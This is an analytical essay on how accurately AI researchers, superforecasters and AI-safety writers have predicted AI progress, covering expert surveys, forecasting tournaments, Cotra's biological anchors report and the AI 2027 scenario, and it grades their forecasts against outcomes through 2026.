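Adamczewski combined the 2023 survey's task and occupation questions into one estimate, in which the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date was 2047 for the task question (HLMI) alone and 2116 for the occupation question alone. He also found that the HLMI result had received far more coverage than the occupation result. The common
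 claim that AI researchers in 2023 expected human-level AI by 2047 therefore uses the earliest of three dates from the same questionnaire.

The respondents also disagreed widely, which a single date doesn't show. A quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Adamczewski found two large clusters of answers, one near 0 and one near 1, on whether machines could do every occupation by 2100, so an average in the middle describes almost nobody's view. Respondents seem to have been only partly aware of how much they disagreed. When Grace's team asked how far their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much".

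### Levermore's score for the 2016 milestones

Nobody can score a forecast for 2061 yet, but some of the survey's forecast dates for narrower milestones had passed by early 2023. Levermore reviewed the 32 narrow tasks from the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry, writing a school essay and winning at poker, and judged that AI had publicly achieved 10 of them, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15.

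He then added up the respondents' probabilities for the 32 tasks to work out how many they had expected, which was about 9. By the same method, a panel that gives each of ten events a 30% chance expects three of them to happen.

Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.19 for the panel's median forecasts, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. He also tested how the forecasts would have scored if the respondents had been uniformly more or less optimistic.

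| Change to the 2016 forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter or longer | 0.26 to 0.27 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

Every change made the score worse, so Levermore concluded that the experts had been fairly accurate about the overall pace and the order of the milestones. He called this a slight reason to trust their forecasts for later dates.

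"Slight" is right, and may even be generous. A forecaster who knew only that about 9 of the 32 tasks would happen, and gave each a 28% chance, would have scored about 0.22. The experts' knowledge of which tasks were easier improved on that score by only 0.03.

The test of moving the dates is also weaker evidence than it seems. Levermore rounded down to the nearest probability the panel had given instead of estimating a full curve for each task, so a task with a 50% chance at five years still counted as 50% at his cut-off of 5.5 years. Lengthening the five years by a fifth gives six, which is past the cut-off, and the forecast drops from 50% to 10%. Many of the answers were five years, so part of the penalty for later dates comes from the rounding.

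### Why the 2022 respondents did so much worse

Alexander graded the same 2016 list for the magazine Asterisk and was even more impressed. By his count, the experts predicted six milestones too early and six too late. The outcome fell outside their 90% confidence interval only once, on Angry Birds.

He then graded the 2022 round. Nine of the milestones had happened by the time he wrote in 2023, all sooner than the 2022 panel expected, and eight had happened before the panel gave them even a 10% chance of happening. Some had already happened when the panel answered. The program Pluribus had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected a machine to reach that level in 2027.

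A respondent might reasonably have thought a question about something already achieved was a trick, or assumed that it meant something harder. But ChatGPT is a fair test, because it came out about three months after the survey closed. Alexander's judges decided that it met five more of the milestones, which the panel had expected to take between four and ten years.

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper also argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that progress in language models had surprised most experts. The skilled forecasters who underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark had made the same kind of mistake, so it was not limited to people filling in a long questionnaire.

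Forecasts from the same population of researchers looked very good in one round and very bad in the next. Alexander suspects this happened because respondents were expressing how hard a problem felt and choosing a number of years to match. He compares this to Platt's law, a joke that forecasts always put human-level AI about thirty years away. If a task that feels moderately hard always gets "six years", a person asked in 2016 says 2022 and a person asked in 2022 says 2028. When the task is achieved in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, even though both people arrived at their answers in the same way.

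The answers suggest that respondents favoured round numbers. In Alexander's list of the 2016 medians, 15 of the 32 fall in 2026, exactly ten years after the survey. In the 2022 list, 16 of the 32 fall in 2027, exactly five years after. Respondents had updated, since their favourite round number fell from ten years to five, but the forecast date for the typical milestone still moved three years later over the six years between surveys. When half the tasks share one date, the list gives little information about their order. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order the 2022 panel expected and the order in which the milestones happened.

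The 2016 panel also did well partly because its errors cancelled out. Levermore notes that AI had moved faster than the panel expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The total of 10 against an expected 9 is therefore weak evidence of how well the panel forecast progress in language models.

The forecasts also benefited from lucky timing. Alexander marks 11 of the 2016 milestones as met, and ChatGPT met five of those at once, about three months before Levermore did his scoring. The outcomes of those five questions were correlated because they all depended on a single product. If OpenAI had released it six months later, the total would probably have been well short of nine, and the same forecasts would have looked too optimistic.

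All of these grades involve judgement. Alexander's two tables even differ on whether AI could transcribe speech as well as a person by 2022. But no plausible regrading would make the 2022 panel accurate, because it was years off on tasks that a free website could do by the end of that year.

### Mathematics, and what researchers thought would be hard

The largest misses were in mathematics. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals in 2066, and to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a very hard contest for undergraduates, in 2051. By 2022 those dates had moved up to 2037 and 2027, the two biggest revisions on the list. The 2023 respondents expected publishable theorems in about 2045 and the solution of a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2050.

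The 2024 round, whose results AI Impacts published in September 2026, did not bring that last date any closer. Todd reports a median of about 2054. The figures for the two rounds may not be strictly comparable, but another year of progress had not persuaded the field that famous problems were within reach. The title of the 2024 report describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026, the month the report came out.

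The proof easily meets the survey's standard of feasibility, since OpenAI's agents needed less than four days. The computing and electricity cost an estimated $10 million or more, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute subject expertise. OpenAI used a model it had not released to the public, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). The survey question is about what a lab could do, so neither the use of an unreleased model nor the unclaimed prize money affects the answer.

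The same proof also meets the milestone for publishable theorems, so the 2016 forecast was about 40 years too late, the 2022 forecast 11 years and the 2023 forecast 19. The 2022 panel's Putnam forecast of 2027, which it had brought forward by 24 years, was more accurate. A lab that can settle a Millennium Prize problem can presumably also win an undergraduate contest, so that date was nearly right.

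Very few people foresaw how quickly AI would take over hard mathematics, so missing it does not show that researchers were worse forecasters than everyone else. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. But the researchers' other answers show that they misjudged which work is difficult for machines. In 2023 they expected that a machine would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house 17 years later, and that one would solve a famous open problem a decade after that. As far as is publicly known, they had the order backwards. When Grace's team asked which existing occupation would be among the last that machines could take over, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners and 49 for managers.

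Researchers may naturally have assumed that what is hard for people like themselves must be hard for machines, and a career spent on difficult technical problems probably strengthens that assumption. The surveys are still good evidence of how hard the field finds a problem at a given moment. Before using one as a forecast, a reader should check whether the predicted date stays the same number of years away from one round to the next, and whether rewording the question would move it by decades. In every round, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved by decades when the question was worded differently. The date for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem was no fewer years away in the 2024 ate than in earlier rounds, two years before AI solved one.

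## Superforecasters and domain experts in tournaments and panels

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys answered a long questionnaire and gained nothing by being right. Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, and some recruit superforecasters, who have already proved accurate on other subjects. Tournament forecasters still expected AI progress to be slower than it was, as the surveyed researchers had, and in 2022 the superforecasters were further off than the domain experts. This suggests that the researchers' errors didn't come only from a lack of practice and incentives.

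### Steinhardt's contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley whose group had helped build the MATH benchmark, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform where experienced forecasters compete for prize money. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave each prediction as a probability distribution, so Steinhardt could check their confidence as well as their accuracy.

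One of the benchmarks was MATH. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. Something Something v2 tests video recognition, and the adversarial version of CIFAR-10 tests whether a program can recognise pictures altered to fool it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
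| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters had expected MATH scores to reach about 52% in 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. Google's Minerva nearly reached that score three years early.

Google published Minerva's score on the day the question closed. Had it waited one more day, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked a little too optimistic. But the forecasters would still have been far too low a year later. They had predicted 21% for June 2023, and by then the best score was 69.6%.

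Better pay and less restrictive software did not stop forecasters from underestimating progress on MATH. Hypermind's 60 to 70 forecasters shared $5,000 per benchmark, or roughly $20 a question each, so they may not have tried very hard, and the software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a team with a strong record and an interest in AI, which worked without that limit. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of the team's forecast for 2026.

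Steinhardt concluded that the progress had been surprising and that the typical machine learning researcher would probably have done even worse than the forecasters. His evidence for the second point was thin, because he had no written predictions from researchers to check. He had expected slower progress than the forecasters did, although he thought himself more optimistic about it than most of his colleagues. One person had also told his group that the MATH benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

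A year later he partly reversed this view. In July 2022 he had published his own forecasts for June 2023, and the actual results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, did about as well. The AI experts in a large 2022 tournament also seemed to be doing better than the superforecasters. Steinhardt suggested that his earlier impression of experts had come from hallway conversations, and that they did better when asked for numbers and offered a reward. He also thought that experts who choose to enter a tournament may be better forecasters than those who don't.

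### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics over four stages. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

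The aim was to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, but they mostly could not on the long-run dangers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

The short-run questions are easier to learn from. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to what AI later achieved. QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long passages of text.

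| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups thought all four outcomes unlikely, but the experts' probabilities were two to four times as high as the superforecasters'. All four outcomes depended largely on how fast language models improved, so the misses are correlated and count for less than four independent misses would.

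At least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest, where the forecast was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%, as a reason not to underestimate progress again. Even so, in the first stage the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, less than five points above the score Minerva had just achieved. Many of them had probably not heard of Minerva's result yet, since the typical first-stage forecast dates from July 2022, weeks after Google published it. They raised their forecasts by October, but the new forecasts were still too low.

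The experts did not make this mistake in the first stage, perhaps only because they followed the news in their own field. Some people knew much more than the news reported, including one participant who declined to forecast MMLU because they had seen GPT-4's score months before the public did. A panel of experts can therefore lack forecasts from the people who know the most.

### Equal accuracy over all 38 questions

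Although the experts did better on AI, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields had almost the same accuracy overall. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and could easily be due to chance.

The experts' advantage disappeared partly because their forecasts about climate technology were further off than the superforecasters'. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

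On both AI and climate, the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Some of their advantage on AI may therefore have come from the optimism of people who work on a technology, rather than from knowing how language models would develop. Thirty-eight questions are too few to separate the two explanations.

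Both groups clearly had some skill. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the 3rd percentile. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one predicting that a quantity will stay the same and the other extending its recent trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

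In 2021, the first of these rules would have predicted a score of 6.9% on MATH for the following year, even further from the result than the forecasters' 12.7%. A method can therefore do very well across a mixed list of questions and still fail on the few about AI.

The median of the participants' answers was more accurate than a typical individual's answers by about one standard deviation. The medians did slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak, and they did not beat the trend rule.

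A median helps when forecasters err in different directions. Suppose three forecasters predict benchmark scores of 30%, 55% and 80%, and the actual score is 50%. Their median is off by 5 points, while their individual forecasts are off by an average of 18. If they had predicted 10%, 13% and 20%, the median would have been off by 37 points, because all three forecasts were too low. On AI benchmarks in 2021 and 2022, most forecasters erred in the same direction.

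### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a larger group in June 2025. The panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Twenty of the industry members work at one of five leading AI companies. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

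Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The experts also took their task seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey. If inattention caused the strange answers in the AI Impacts surveys, this panel should have avoided them.

Most of the panel's questions are about 2030 or later, but AI has already overtaken several of its forecasts.

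| Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem? | 60% chance by 2040 | OpenAI announced an AI proof for one in September 2026 |
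| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

FrontierMath's problems resemble ones that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to score 90% or more by 2030. The FrontierMath results in the table come from Todd, a member of the panel. He predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, but it had already scored 40% by the end of 2025.

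The experts disagreed widely on the Millennium Prize question, with a quarter putting the chance below 30% and another quarter putting it above 81%. The quarter with the higher estimates now look more accurate, although giving a high probability for 2040 is very different from predicting 2026.

The result on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, is less precise than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives the median expert's forecasts for the benchmark, and one reader of that post pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of them (33%). The median forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems, so it missed by about three. Todd gives a figure of 53% for the end of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's.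 But even at 33%, AI reached the experts' forecast for 2030 about five years early.

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours completes 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year: 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth that the panel had expected by December had happened in under three weeks, though it was too early to count the forecasts as wrong.

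The experts' longer-range answers are harder to defend. The median expert expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months, but then to take at least three years to reach eight hours, in 2030. Both steps multiply the horizon by about 2.3. Some experts may have thought that progress would slow, or that METR would run out of long enough tasks. Still, the experts seem to have considered each question separately, much as the AI Impacts respondents apparently did with tasks and occupations.

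Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Todd notes that the superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion in July. He adds, however, that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

The 23% that Murphy and colleagues first reported as the chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 is actually a predicted share of panellists' votes for that scenario. It comes from the question whose write-up the institute later corrected. Someone who thought 30% of the panel would choose that scenario should have answered 30%, whether they were 99% sure of that share or only 51% sure.

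### How the superforecasters moved ahead of the experts

In the panel's first four surveys, all in 2025, superforecasters and experts mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. By spring 2026 this had reversed on some questions. The median superforecaster expected an eight-hour time horizon in 2028, and the median expert expected it in 2030. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The superforecasters' median date for it was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100, which each group gave an 80% chance.

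The superforecasters had also changed their minds more. Both groups had estimated AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average was still slightly lower, so they had not become more optimistic than the experts about AI in general. They were more worried on one question in the May and June 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% from experts.

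The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on the same questions. In early 2026 the panel forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters. They are arguably the domain experts in forecasting, and they gave the earliest date of any group, with a median of 2028. Good Judgment, a company that organises professional superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary had left out the nuance in the full report. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems had probably matched superforecasters, though its data did not show that any had surpassed them.

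### METR's trial with software developers

Experts have also expected too much of AI. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools.

Before the results of its trial were out, METR asked economists and machine learning experts to predict how much AI would cut programmers' time per task. The economists predicted 39% and the machine learning experts 38%. The programmers themselves had predicted 24%. In fact, they took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, and afterwards they still believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

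The machine learning experts did no better than the economists, so knowing how the models worked was no advantage here. Both groups may have reasoned from what AI could do on benchmarks, where a program only has to pass a set of tests. But the programmers were working in large codebases that they understood far better than the AI did, and they had to check and fix what it wrote.

METR's later work suggests that this result did not last long. In February 2026 it reported signs that newer tools were speeding programmers up, but it did not trust its own estimate. Many programmers were no longer willing to work without AI, even for pay, and some did not submit the tasks they most wanted AI to help with. The trial could not measure the savings on those tasks, so it probably understated the benefit. The specialists had still been wrong by a wide margin about the tools of early 2025.

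Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus. The review found weak and inconclusive signs that the crowd there had also expected progress too soon.

### Why skill in geopolitics carried over poorly

Most superforecasters proved themselves on questions such as whether a leader would leave office or a war would break out within a few months. The answer to such questions is usually no. If 5% of the events happen, a forecaster who says 5% every time gets a Brier score of 0.0475, close to the perfect score of 0, without knowing anything about the countries involved. Good forecasters improve on this by noticing the exceptions, but they learn to start by assuming that little will change.

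This is a poor starting point for an AI benchmark. Todd lists a related mistake among his own. He had not fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. Someone who expects another two points every year predicts 12% five years after the start, while someone who expects it to keep doubling predicts 64%. Scores can't keep doubling past 100%, but a forecaster who adds a fixed number of points each year will make predictions that are far too low for most of the rise.

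Superforecasters also like to start with how often an event has happened in similar past cases. For a Millennium Prize problem, there were hardly any such cases. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer from the Forecasting Research Institute remarks that one solved problem out of seven isn't much to go on. The superforecaster replies that the question hadn't felt harder to him than others, and that you can tell only from the results whether a question was hard.

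Forecasters who knew where to look could have found comparable cases for benchmarks. Scores on LAMBADA, an older test in which a program supplies the last word of a passage, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Scores on MATH later rose by almost exactly the same amount over a slightly longer period. Anyone who had collected a few dozen such histories in 2021 would have had reason to give sudden jumps a much higher probability.

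Technical knowledge would have helped too. In mid-2021 the published results on MATH came from models that mostly answered without effective written working, and nobody had yet trained a very large model on a large amount of technical text. A forecaster who understood this could see several simple improvements that no one had tried, while one who saw only a score of 6.9% and a warning from the benchmark's creators about slow progress had little reason to expect 50%. But this knowledge didn't guarantee a good forecast, since the benchmark's creators had it and were surprised as well.

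These handicaps can shrink with practice. The superforecasters on the institute's panel have now spent more than a year on AI questions and seen many of their forecasts fail, which may be why they have revised their forecasts more than the experts have. In 2025 METR also found the two groups close together on the chance that AI progress would accelerate threefold if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The median expert put that chance at 20.5% and the median superforecaster at 18%.

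Expecting slow change may still make sense when forecasting how quickly people adopt AI. The same superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expected driverless taxis to spread slowly because companies would have to deal with regulations city by city, and he forecast that the taxis would make up less than 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027.

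## Forecasters from the AI safety community

Members of the AI safety community had been thinking about AI for years, whereas superforecasters built their reputations on other subjects and came to AI late. Several members of the community published long, detailed forecasts before ChatGPT appeared. Few were established machine learning researchers at the time, so they most closely match the outsiders in the popular story. Their forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly held up better than those of the surveyed researchers and the superforecasters. Their forecasts of politics, revenue and public opinion were less accurate, and they graded much of their own work.

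### The biological anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a 169-page report on when AI would be able to transform the world economy. Her method starts from the brain, and people call it "biological anchors" for that reason. Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* breaks it into steps roughly like these:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does.
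2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a neural network that does as much.
3. Reduce that figure for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same result from less computation.
4. Find the year in which somebody could afford the rest, as chips get cheaper and budgets grow.

Nobody knows which biological quantity is the right comparison, so Cotra used several and took a weighted average. Some were based on the human brain, with different allowances for how far ahead an AI would need to plan. Another was the total computation in animal brains over the course of evolution, most of it in nematode worms.

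Cotra's median forecast was in the 2050s. Researchers surveyed in 2022 expected high-level machine intelligence in 2060, so the safety community's best-known forecast was at first not far from the field's. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Cotra moved her median to 2040. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, Alexander examined what had gone wrong with Cotra's model and found that most of it had worked. AI had improved mainly because of computing power, as she assumed, and she had roughly foreseen how fast spending would grow and chip prices would fall. But she had assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the research group Epoch AI later put the figure at about 200%.

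Cotra had warned readers about this number. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She lowered that rate because researchers can probably improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on general intelligence. But matching AlexNet was an easy target by then, and efficiency was rising much faster on harder problems. The same study reported halving times of six months or less on several other tasks.

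A simplified version of the calculation shows how much this mattered. Suppose the goal requires 10^12 times the effective computation of GPT-3, where effective computation means raw computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency. The wait in years is then 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which effective computation grows each year.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective computation | Wait |
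|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 30% efficiency gain | 3.6 times | 22 years |
| The image-recognition figure, 68% | 4.7 times | 18 years |
| Epoch's 200%, other inputs unchanged | 8.3 times | 13 years |
| All of Epoch's figures | 10.7 times | 12 years |

One input caused nearly all the error. Cotra's decision to lower the image-recognition figure accounted for about four years, and relying on that figure in the first place accounted for about five. (Her full model gives later dates than the table because its growth eventually slows.) John Croxton put Epoch's figures into researcher Tom Davidson's updated version of the model and got 2030.

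*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that the method was unsound. Multiplying several rough guesses can work well if each is roughly right. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two, in random directions, the product is typically off by a factor of less than five. But averaging several anchors doesn't help if they have nothing to do with the answer. On this view, readers should have taken the nematodes as a sign that the whole process had lost touch with reality. The reply also credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with rejecting the anchors in advance and expecting an earlier date.

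Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The table supports his account of what went wrong, since the growth rate alone can explain the error. But the table can't show that the anchors were right, because nobody yet knows how much computation human-level AI takes.

Alexander's grading is also limited because human-level AI had not arrived when he wrote. He judged the 2050s median against what other forecasters believed in 2026, and he is one of those forecasters himself. Only the model's inputs can be checked against known outcomes. The blog Cold Takes had earlier defended the report by saying it was never meant to pinpoint a year. That is fair, but the report also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that now look typical. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research,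 had attributed such overconfidence partly to Cotra's use of single fixed values for quantities such as algorithmic progress. A range of values would have spread her final dates more widely.

### What 2026 Looks Like

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had trained in philosophy and would later work at OpenAI, posted a story about AI called "What 2026 Looks Like". He wrote it one year at a time, from 2022 to 2026, making each year as realistic as he could given the years before it.

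*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) lists what Kokotajlo got right, most of it technical. He expected language models to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then to act as agents. He predicted that by 2023 companies would earn back what they spent on training runs of more than $100 million. He put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10^25 operations, and expected 2026 to be the age of the AI assistant.

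His forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed, as Nardo also notes. For example, he expected the internet to split into territories under rival regimes of censorship and propaganda. He also expected some technical advances later than they came. He thought AI would take until 2025 to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022.

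*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by another LessWrong user, splits the forecast for 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions and grades each one.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of claims that were fully right fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, as expected when each year's forecast builds on the last. The evaluator was most impressed by the claims about revenue and the size of training runs, and by Kokotajlo's expectation that the models of 2024 would not be much bigger than those of 2023.

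This is a remarkable result for an essay written more than a year before ChatGPT, and someone other than Kokotajlo graded it. But he attached no probabilities to the individual claims, so no one can calculate a Brier score. The evaluator also had to decide where one prediction ended and the next began, and someone who divided the political passages more finely would have counted more misses. Kokotajlo reviewed the essay himself for Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

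### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. On 3 April 2025 he and four co-authors published a more detailed scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In it, a leading company automates its programming early in 2027, uses the resulting AI systems to speed up its research, and has superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by the end of that year.

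*AI 2027* uses the single year its authors considered most likely, but many readers took it for their median, the date by which they thought the event had an even chance of happening. Their medians were somewhat later because the possible dates stretch far into the future. Someone might give 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, and still think it 80% likely that the event will happen in some other year or never. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they knowingly gave up some plausibility for detail.

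Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers with events. They used a pace multiplier, which is 1 if the world is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 if it is moving half as fast. In its simplest form:

pace = time the scenario allowed for a change ÷ time the change took

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months, reaching that value in October, so its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year compared with a predicted $18 billion.

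Lifland and Kokotajlo combined many such comparisons and concluded in February 2026 that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had placed superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 32 months after its publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take about 49 months and arrive in the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they put it about a year later than that.

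The 65% figure depends heavily on the method of averaging. The authors averaged by category, but averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, with a median of 84%. In the comparison with METR's time horizons, AI progressed at 1.04 times the pace the authors' model predicted, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

In July 2026 they raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August to between 70% and 90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that they had also dropped some older predictions from the comparison, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025. They had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% on one of those benchmarks, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs, but the best result was 74.5%. Part of the improvement in pace may therefore come from removing questions on which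 progress had been slow.

In the August update, the authors reported that the scenario's section for early 2026, on automated coding, had held up well, but they were also frank about their misses. They had expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects into one by the middle of the year, and it had not. Their largest numerical error was on how much attention the public would pay to AI. Kokotajlo had been weakest on the same subjects in 2021.

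By November the authors thought events had moved faster than they had forecast. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in the scenario. Unless someone deliberately slows development, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

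This does not simply vindicate the authors, because less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Either the model was badly wrong about the near future or METR's estimate is too high. METR itself would not have been surprised by a total acceleration figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3.

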